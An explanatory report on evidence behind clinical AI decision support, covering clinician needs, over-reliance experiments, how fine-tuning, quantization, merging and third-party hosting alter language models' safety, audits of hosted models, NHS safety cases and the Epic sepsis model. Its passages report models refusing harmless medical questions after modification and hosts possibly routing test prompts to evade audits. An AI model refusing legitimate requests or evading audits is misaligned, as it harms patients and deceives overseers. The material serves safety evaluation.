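Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked what information clinicians received and needed, and what they thought of three ways of documenting the same model. The three were a model card, Model Facts (a short summary based on the fact boxes used for medicines) and TRIPOD-AI (a checklist for scientific papers about prediction models).

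Clinicians most wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. To judge this, they needed to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developer had excluded. They also wanted familiar statistics, such as false positives, alongside the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. A high AUC means the model ranks patients well, but it doesn't show how many sick patients a hospital would miss at a particular cut-off.

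They wanted all this inside the software, where they could find it while treating a patient, and they also wanted training and practice sessions. The participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, although Model Facts left out some of the information about training data that clinicians considered essential. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which could have affected their preferences.

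Warnings were more controversial. Clinicians expected people to ignore or forget disclaimers, and some worried about too many pop-ups. The AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions outside the model's intended use, but some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves. One pointed out that a patient of 72 can be fitter than their age suggests. But Mingels and colleagues cite a case in which blocking might have helped. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment, but others used it to choose initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations.

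Clinicians elsewhere also want local evidence and some understanding of how the system works. A cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that an AI system was safe "in our patients and in our hospital". In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights.

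These answers are a better guide to what a document should contain than to whether anyone will use it. The Dutch clinicians asked for training, but in the CAIDX interviews a hospital's chief information officer said that physicians in particular tended to skip the training that AI systems such as speech recognition require. Many of the Dutch clinicians also admitted that they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model.

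### When patients' results contradict the AI

Clinicians who never read the documentation might still learn from experience that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

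The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment, it did not work at all.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
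| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment, with a Cohen's d of 0.91 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second, where d is the average difference between the two groups of patients divided by the standard deviation of that difference across physicians. The effect on the ratings was smaller, at 0.70 and 0.69.

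Following the label may have kept physicians from getting the evidence they needed. In the first experiment, they left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. They left about 13 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. But a shortage of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, of whom about 13 would have recovered, and still rated a useless drug at 47.

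Evidence should pass back up the chain, but a hospital that expects its nurses to report bad advice from the triage assistant is relying on them to notice it. If the nurses trust the assistant's ratings as these physicians trusted the labels, the software firm could receive few complaints and wrongly conclude that its product works well.

The experiments do not show whether better documentation would have helped. The physicians did not know whether the AI was experimental or validated. Vinas and colleagues suspect that most assumed somebody had validated it, and that telling them it was experimental would have made them pay more attention to the recoveries. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The physicians also had no medical history or knowledge of the disease to draw on, so deferring to the AI was more reasonable than it would be with a familiar illness.

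A physician's stated view of the AI's reliability also did not predict how often they gave the drug. By contrast, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' trust consistently predicted whether they accepted an AI's recommendations. It also found that their decisions became much worse when the AI was wrong and they often could not tell good recommendations from bad ones.

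### Experiments on cards, warnings and pauses

Few controlled experiments have tested whether a card, label or warning about a system's evidence changes how much people rely on it. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 22 empirical studies of documentation and found limited evidence that it leads to better outcomes. A 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd came fairly close to testing how documentation affects readers. Practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to decide what to do about them. Winecoff and Bogen do not give an effect size, and noticing a concern does not necessarily lead to a different decision.

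Other experiments have changed what users see while they make a decision. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how often people relied on an AI system, because questionnaires about trust can be unreliable. It compared explanations of what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Only explanations that gave ranges of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the information about the case. Greater reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right. Explanations also do not always affect reliance. Two of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found no change in reliance despite added explanations or closer integration into clinicians' work.

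A forced pause had a clearer benefit in *Adjust for Trust* (2025). When users' trust was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before making a final decision. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When their trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking appeared before the recommendation, but did not reduce under-reliance. The pause came when people could still reconsider the advice, whereas a nurse may have read a model card months earlier, if at all. But a pause adds no information about whether anyone has tested the system on similar patients.

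A direct test would show the validation results to a random half of the nurses and measure how often each half followed correct and incorrect advice. Suppose that, for each half, the triage assistant is right about 900 patients and wrong about 100, and a nurse who rejects its advice makes the opposite decision. Nurses who don't see the results follow 95% of the correct advice and 70% of the incorrect advice, so they make 45 + 70 = 115 mistakes. Nurses who see them follow 85% of the correct advice and 50% of the incorrect advice, so they make 135 + 50 = 185 mistakes. If the test measured only how often nurses followed incorrect advice, showing them the results would appear to help.

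## Whether test results still hold after a model is modified or hosted by another company

The test results available to a nurse using a triage assistant may describe a different model from the one the assistant runs on. The software firm that supplies the assistant may have trained the developer's model further, compressed it to run on cheaper computers, or rented it from a company that runs its own copy. Researchers have measured the effects of these changes, mostly by running the same tests on the original and changed versions. They have found that ordinary, well-meant changes often alter a model's safety results, sometimes for the better, and that the type of change does not reliably predict the effect. A deployer therefore cannot assume that the developer's safety results apply to a changed model.

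### Three ways to change a model

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights or adds a small set of new ones. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that third parties often make such copies with a single command and usually check only that the copy is still capable. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them, and needs no further training.

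Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, with comparatively little data. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this safety training often changes the weights only modestly, so later training for an unrelated purpose can overwrite those changes. Rounding or merging the weights could also disturb refusals without making the model noticeably worse at anything else.

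### Fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when nobody intended it to. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), this and later studies found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage safety. A firm cannot prevent this by screening its training data for dangerous content, because the examples contain none.

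In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of five open models on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, with 9,000 examples per task. They gave the original and fine-tuned models harmful requests from three standard test sets and counted how often each model complied. The average compliance rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, but the models differed greatly.

| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
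|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% |

The training task also mattered. Llama-3-8B complied with 34.1% of the harmful requests after training to answer yes-or-no questions, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning, but with 44.8% after training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who knew only that a firm had fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 9,000 harmless examples could not have told whether the model had become more or less safe.

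These rates come from an automated judge and depend heavily on which judge is used. When Wang and colleagues gave a second AI judge a sample of replies from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, it labelled 80 of 2,400 (3.3%) as harmful, whereas the main judge's rate for those versions was 42.9%. Both judges labelled more replies as harmful after fine-tuning than before, so the evidence for an increase is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

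Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had already published, whereas Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves. Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's own chat version. One of the eight was Meta's earlier version, not yet trained to follow instructions, which had the largest gap. Without it, the average gap is 3.1 points. This figure is not an estimate for published models in general, because the sample also includes a model whose maker deliberately weakened its refusals, and Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models.

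Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were about as safe as the original on average, but their average score for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. One of the four gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on harmless requests. A hospital that looked only at the safety score would have considered that model an improvement, even though an assistant that refuses to discuss an overdose could harm a patient. Safety notes in the model cards were little help in predicting these changes, since models with and without notes showed both small and large ones.

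A hospital needs a triage assistant to do much more than refuse dangerous requests. Some studies have tested how medical fine-tuning affects safety more broadly, and most of their results are discouraging. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The medical model with 8 billion parameters scored 20% lower on safety, and the one with 32 billion scored 24% lower. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned model handled safety-critical contradictions worse than the model it was built from and was less fair to different demographic groups. But medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant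 Control* (2026) found that it consistently improved safety in one case, though it reduced safety in several others.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found modest harm after fine-tuning three very small models on healthcare, legal and financial data. Among the models that already had safety training, harmful compliance rose by 3.3 points on average, and by 10.3 points for one model trained on healthcare data. Another model at first appeared to show a much larger collapse, but this was a scoring error. The scoring software recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe, and it counted many of the model's refusals as compliance because they used curly apostrophes.

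Fine-tuning a model the same way twice can produce different safety results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment that repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. Paramkusham cites the paper as evidence that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up can substantially alter a model's safety results. A firm that retrains its assistant the same way every month therefore cannot rely on last month's tests for the new model.

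### Making safety training last

One way to make safety more durable is to rewrite dangerous text in the data a model first learns from. Shang and colleagues took a small model that other researchers had trained in this way and used it as a teacher. An ordinary model, the student, wrote replies, and the teacher guided its choice of each word. After later fine-tuning, the student's rate of harmful compliance rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with only the usual safety training. The teacher scored only 27.4% on tests of general ability, against the student's 48.2%, which is a good reason not to use the teacher directly.

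Other researchers repair the model after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues built a small add-on for each model that restores its refusals, and adjusted the add-on's strength for each new task. It cut the average rate of harmful compliance from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the original models' 32.2%, and barely changed accuracy on the tasks. Han and Takahashi's patch raised the Llama models' safety score by 8.5 points, more than they had lost in fine-tuning, but it was harder to make the Qwen models safer without also making them refuse more harmless requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that protects refusals during fine-tuning, including on medical questions, but slightly lowers task performance.

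In each of these studies, the researchers tested their own method. Paramkusham tried three known strategies on very small models, and none made the safety-trained models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data raised harmful compliance by 9.6 points on average. The add-on from Wang and colleagues works only on models with a compatible architecture, needs some safety examples from the new field, and has been tested only on single text messages. These methods may well reduce the harm from fine-tuning, but a firm that uses one has changed its model again, so it still has to test the model.

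### Quantization

A firm that compresses a model may check only that it still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough on 51 combinations of model and format. In nine, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit formats, and none used a format with five or more bits.

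Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of harmful requests, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a different test, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than its original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

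Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was about zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the effect. The change in behaviour therefore depended on exactly how the software had rounded the weights. A different 4-bit format affected neither model, so a hospital can infer very little from the label "4-bit".

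Averages across models can hide how compression affects individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of models refused, on average, 18.6% of harmless requests before 4-bit compression and 19.1% after, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 points in another.

A company can also lower the precision without changing the weights. While a model generates text, it keeps intermediate results about the conversation in a cache, and compressing the cache saves memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures what share of the harmful requests that models refused at full precision they answered with a compressed cache. The share was at most 10% at 8 bits and between 50% and 96% at 2 bits. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model's file, as in Zhao's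 framework, would not reveal the compression, because the file stays the same.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, whose overall compliance rate hardly changed, received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that compression has done harm, and it is better to compare overall rates on the same requests.

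### Merging

Training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to make it overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with the raw versions they were made from, which can make a model's confidence more realistic and sometimes improve its accuracy. These are their results for Gemma-3-12B.

| Share of the chat version | Toxicity test (higher is safer) | Hazardous knowledge (lower is safer) | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
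|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 39.8% |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 41.4% |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 44.1% |
| 0% | 43.2 | 56.2 | 42.4% |

Adding a tenth of the raw model lowered the toxicity score by 28 points, whereas a drop in proportion to the mix would have been about 4. A firm that tracked only accuracy and hazardous knowledge would have seen accuracy improve and hazardous knowledge barely change, and might have released the merged model with confidence.

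Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the raw model and no merged version was less safe than that. Their own figures show a small exception for Qwen2.5-7B, whose merged versions scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on the toxicity test, slightly less safe than the raw model's 60.3. The comparison with the raw model is also of little use to a hospital, which would be replacing the chat version. However, the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes merges that restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

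### Small models and automated judges

Most of these studies used models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models behind many commercial products. There is little evidence that larger models withstand changes better, and in *JMedEthicBench* the larger medical model lost more safety than the smaller one. The tests also rely on a few sets of harmful requests, mostly sent as single messages, so they are a poor guide to how an assistant would handle a nurse's hurried notes.

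Automated judges or keyword searches scored nearly all the replies. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand as a check. For Qwen2.5-3B, the AI judge marked 21.1% of replies as harmful and Kaya marked 38.3%, largely because the judge missed replies that hit the length limit soon after they began to comply. The increase from quantization was 19.4 points (range 6 to 33) under the human labels and 6.2 points under the judge's. Errors of this size make it unwise to rely on any single figure, but they do not weaken the case for testing each changed model, which is based on how much the results vary.

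### When another company runs the model

A firm can end up with a different model without changing anything itself, because many firms send requests to a hosting company instead of running the model themselves. Several hosts may offer the same open model, and any of them might quantize it to save money, fine-tune it or get a setting wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) looked at nine hosts in *Model Equality Testing* and found that only two disclosed changes that would affect the model's replies.

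Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's own service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It also cites a comparison of companies hosting Kimi K2, an open model, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

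A firm cannot detect such changes by sending one question twice and comparing the answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same model, with random word choice switched off, gave 80 different answers to one question over 1,000 runs. Tiny differences in the order of calculations were enough. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a statistical one, which they call model equality testing:

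1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect ten replies to each prompt from the published weights, run on a trusted computer, and ten from the hosted service.
3. Compare the replies to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets: the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the service's set, minus twice the average between the sets.
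5. Shuffle the replies into two random groups many times, and see how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

Suppose two replies from the reference model match in 12 positions on average, two replies from the service match in 14, and a reply from the model matches a reply from the service in 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the service ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles produced a distance of 6 or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, so it can miss real changes.

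The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, so a customer cannot use them as a reference. But the customer can save replies when it tests the service and compare later replies with them. The comparison would show the triage firm that the developer had silently replaced the model, provided the firm had saved replies before the change.

### Audits of hosted models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 hosted versions of four Llama models matched the weights that Meta had published. Eleven failed. A service running the published weights had at most a 1% chance of failing, so chance alone would explain less than one of the failures. All of Perplexity's services failed and all of Together AI's passed. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded Together AI, although they state that they shared nothing with any of the hosts before publication.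 Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, so either it quantized only services that weren't tested or a quantized model can pass. The services may have changed in the more than two years since the test, so the results don't show which host to choose now.

A dishonest host could try to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that reduces this risk by using ordinary-looking prompts and requesting only one reply to each. The test ranks each reply among many replies from the reference model to the same prompt, according to how predictable the words are. If the models are the same, the reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. On five hosted models from three companies, the results closely matched those of other tests.

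Audits in 2026 looked for subtler problems. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from a Tencent laboratory, checked seven hosted services and found differences in long outputs that varied from one service to another. A short test could miss these differences, which matter most for AI agents that work through many steps. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reused data from the 2024 study and found that a simple classifier could recognise quantized copies of a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with an 8-billion-parameter one. Failing to find a difference is therefore much weaker evidence for some models than for others.

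*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) deals with resellers, which pass requests on to other companies. A reseller might replace the advertised model for every request or only for some. If it replaces the model for 5% of requests at random, a check of 20 requests has a 36% chance of containing no replies from the substitute. With 100 requests, that chance falls to 0.6%, but the checker would still have to recognise about five replies from the substitute among the 100.

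Hosts could make checking easier by cooperating. Karvonen and colleagues showed that when the host and the checker use the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose cryptographically checking a small share of requests to confirm that the host ran the right model. These checks slowed the service by less than 1%. A hospital acting alone is unlikely to get either form of cooperation from a host, but a large software firm might be able to write one into a contract.

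*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, May 2026) found that services offering the same open model differed in speed, reliability, error messages and the longest text they could accept. A length limit could affect safety if it cut off the part of a patient's notes that mentions an allergy. The study did not test whether the hosts' weights matched. Its authors have a commercial interest in showing that hosts differ, because they all belong to the team behind AI Ping, and the study uses AI Ping's own logs to report that choosing between hosts for each request cut the cost of one model by 37.8%.

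### Why a difference may not matter for safety

An equality test can show that a service's replies differ from the original model's, but not that they are more dangerous. Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original's replies word for word on no more than 35% of requests, yet they complied with harmful requests at about the same overall rate. When Gao and colleagues compared hosted models on programming problems, the distance between two models explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A service could also fail the test without being more harmful if it used a different setting for how varied its replies should be.

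A hosted model could pass an equality test based on Wikipedia passages and still give worse answers about chest pain. When Kaya applied half the usual rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but its compliance with harmful requests had already fallen by 5.8 points. An equality test is therefore most useful as an inexpensive way to detect when safety tests need repeating. A firm should repeat them whenever the equality test fails, and from time to time even if it passes.

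### What a deployer would need to retest

Nobody has established a minimum set of tests for a changed model, but the evidence suggests different priorities for different changes.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the task, refusal of harmful and harmless requests, and results for each patient group, after every round of training |
| Quantization of the weights or cache | The same tests, on the exact version and settings that the hospital will use, side by side with the original |
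| Merging | The same tests, plus toxicity and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| New host for an open model | An equality test with the firm's own prompts, including the longest realistic notes, then the safety tests |
| Silent update of a closed model | A regular equality test against saved replies, then the safety tests if anything has changed |

The hospital would probably depend on the software firm for most of this, since the hospital may not know that anything has changed. The contract could require the firm to report every change listed in the table. Chae and colleagues propose a similar measure, safety cards that expire when someone modifies the model. The firm can reuse its test cases and list of hazards, so a retest should cost much less than the original work.

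A retest also has to show that the modified model still meets the safety limit, and finding no statistically significant change does not show that. Suppose the firm quantizes the assistant and reruns it on the 800 emergencies from its first test. The original underrated 2 of them, and the new version underrates 8 others. If quantization had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would still occur about 11% of the time, so the firm could accurately report no statistically significant change. But the hospital's safety case requires that the assistant underrate no more than 1 in 100 emergencies, and with 8 errors in 800, the new version's true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%.

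## What happened to the evidence in hospitals and in military use

Hospitals have used other companies' software for years, so there are figures on how often they check it. In England, national standards call for one safety case from the manufacturer and another from each organisation that uses the product, but a 2025 study found that most products had neither on file. In the US, most hospitals with predictive models say they test them on their own patients, although small rural hospitals do this less. The history of one widely used sepsis model shows how much such a test can reveal. There is far less public evidence about military use, where even the developer may not know what its model did.

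### Two safety cases for one product

The National Health Service (NHS) in England divides safety assurance for health IT between two standards. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer of a system identifies how it could harm patients, reduces the risks and argues in a safety case that the result is acceptably safe. Under DCB0160, each organisation that deploys the system does the same for its own setting. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital that buys the product needs its own. Both the manufacturer and the deploying organisation must have a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee the work.

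According to Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must hand over a safety case report that describes the risks it found, the controls it built into the product, and any controls it has transferred to the deployer. A transferred control is much like an assumption of use, for example that nurses always enter a blood pressure reading. ISO 14971, the international standard on the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to disclose only the risks that remain and lets it keep its other risk documents private.

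The DCB standards cover medical device software only when it is part of a health IT system, so they leave out medical AI that is a standalone product or runs inside an X-ray machine.

The Welsh Ambulance Service's plans for an AI system show what a local safety case can add. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) set out to write one for Danish software that listens to emergency calls and warns the call handler of a possible cardiac arrest. The developer had trained the software on Danish, Swedish, American English and Australian English, and was still testing it on British English. The Welsh service also takes calls in Welsh, possibly too few to train the software on. In an earlier Danish trial, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers did, but handlers who received its warnings did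 not improve significantly. The developer's accuracy figures could therefore be correct but still be poor evidence of what would happen in Wales.

### What NHS organisations had on file

No central body monitors whether organisations follow the two standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the bodies that plan local care) in England. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 reported how many digital health technologies they were using, a total of 14,747. A product used by fifty hospitals counts fifty times because each hospital needs its own safety case. The total includes software with and without AI, which the study does not separate.

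| Safety cases on file | Technologies | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

Each share includes only organisations that answered the relevant questions. Some organisations did not answer every question, so the denominators differ and the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. All four denominators are well below 14,747 because many organisations knew how many technologies they had but not how many had a safety case.

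Oskrochi and colleagues therefore extrapolated the study's headline figure of more than 10,000 technologies without documented assurance, which Digital Health News repeated in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. Organisations reported 5,982 such technologies, and the researchers applied roughly the same rate to the rest. The real number could be higher, since an organisation that cannot say which safety cases it holds may well hold fewer.

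The table also shows roughly where the handoff failed. About 26% of technologies had a manufacturer's safety case on file, but a third of these had no local one, so nobody had documented whether the manufacturer's assumptions held in that organisation. About a fifth of the technologies with a local safety case lacked the manufacturer's, so the organisation had assessed them without having on file the evidence it was entitled to see.

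The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its technologies. The overall figure was lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many technologies tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations, including one trust with 50 technologies, had both safety cases for every technology they used, while sixteen had no safety cases at all.

### Why a missing file does not prove a product unsafe

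The study measured what organisations could find in their records. One respondent said that suppliers should provide the manufacturer's safety case by default, so the organisation neither asked for it when buying software nor recorded it. The manufacturer may have been thorough and the product may be safe, but a hospital that has never seen the safety case doesn't know which controls it is supposed to apply.

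Oskrochi and colleagues also had no data on how risky each technology was, so a simple booking tool could count as much as a system for prescribing drugs. Organisations disagreed about which technologies to include. Some trusts reported only 3 and one reported 1,115, and one respondent thought the standards covered only its five core record systems. If many organisations undercounted in this way, the number of technologies without a safety case is larger than the study suggests.

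Some of the missing files are for old software. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for many years without trouble, which is how people once reasoned about the Nimrod. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that took years to find. One supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart disease, gave some patients wrong scores between 2009 and 2016, affecting at least 260,000 people. This is a good reason not to treat long use as proof of safety, but it does not show that a safety case would have revealed the error, and Oskrochi and colleagues do not report whether the calculator had one.

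Having the files does not prove much either, because the study did not assess their quality. Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that were lightly edited templates, that nobody updated after the software changed, or that one organisation took from another without adapting. Safety officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training.

They also have little time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers, probably an overestimate because most officers had other duties. Trusts in the original study used an average of 107 technologies, or about 82 for each full-time officer. An officer working 220 days a year could spend less than three days on each. That might be enough time to assess a booking system, but it is hardly enough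 for a triage assistant whose underlying model changes every few months.

Two of the original study's four authors have clinical safety roles at the company Curistica, so they may benefit professionally if hospitals take clinical safety more seriously. This matters more for their recommendations than for the counts, which came from the NHS organisations.

Organisations must at present "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is a weaker duty than the legal requirement Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Parliament has since created stronger powers, which future versions are likely to use. NHS England also accepts that the current versions do not deal adequately with AI, and it invited views on revising them until 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

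Oskrochi and colleagues want a public database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to share their local ones. The database would let a hospital see at once that a supplier had no safety case. Sharing local cases would save time and spread warnings, but it could encourage more hospitals to copy an assessment written for somewhere else.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict which patients would develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its case is the best-known example of what a local test would have found, which a count of files cannot show.

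The usual measure of how well such a model ranks patients is the AUROC (also called the AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). An external validation published in 2021, which tested the model on data from a setting that played no part in its development, found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026).

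In 100 pairs of patients, each pairing one who had sepsis with one who did not, the model would have ranked about 63 pairs correctly, not the 76 to 83 that Epic's figures suggested. Guessing would get 50 right, so the model beat chance by at most half as much as those figures suggested. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which the model's standard alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases and were correct 12% of the time. For every 100 patients with sepsis, staff would have received 33 correct alerts and about 242 false ones.

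Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating their suspicion, which does not help the patient. Epic's definition of sepsis was also not a clinical one. A developer that relies on billing codes, for example, is partly testing how well the model predicts what a hospital will charge for.

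The model also worked much better in some hospitals than in others. Patel and colleagues pooled three external studies with 922,754 cases and got an average AUROC of 0.65, but 99.7% of the variation between the results could not be explained by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the three sites where it tested the model, but a hospital that bought the model could not tell from them whether it would work as well there.

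### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version in 2022, which a hospital can train on its own past records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic based this version on a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had just started using it. This time, the outside results were similar to or better than the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version also outperformed the old one at all four systems.

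| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
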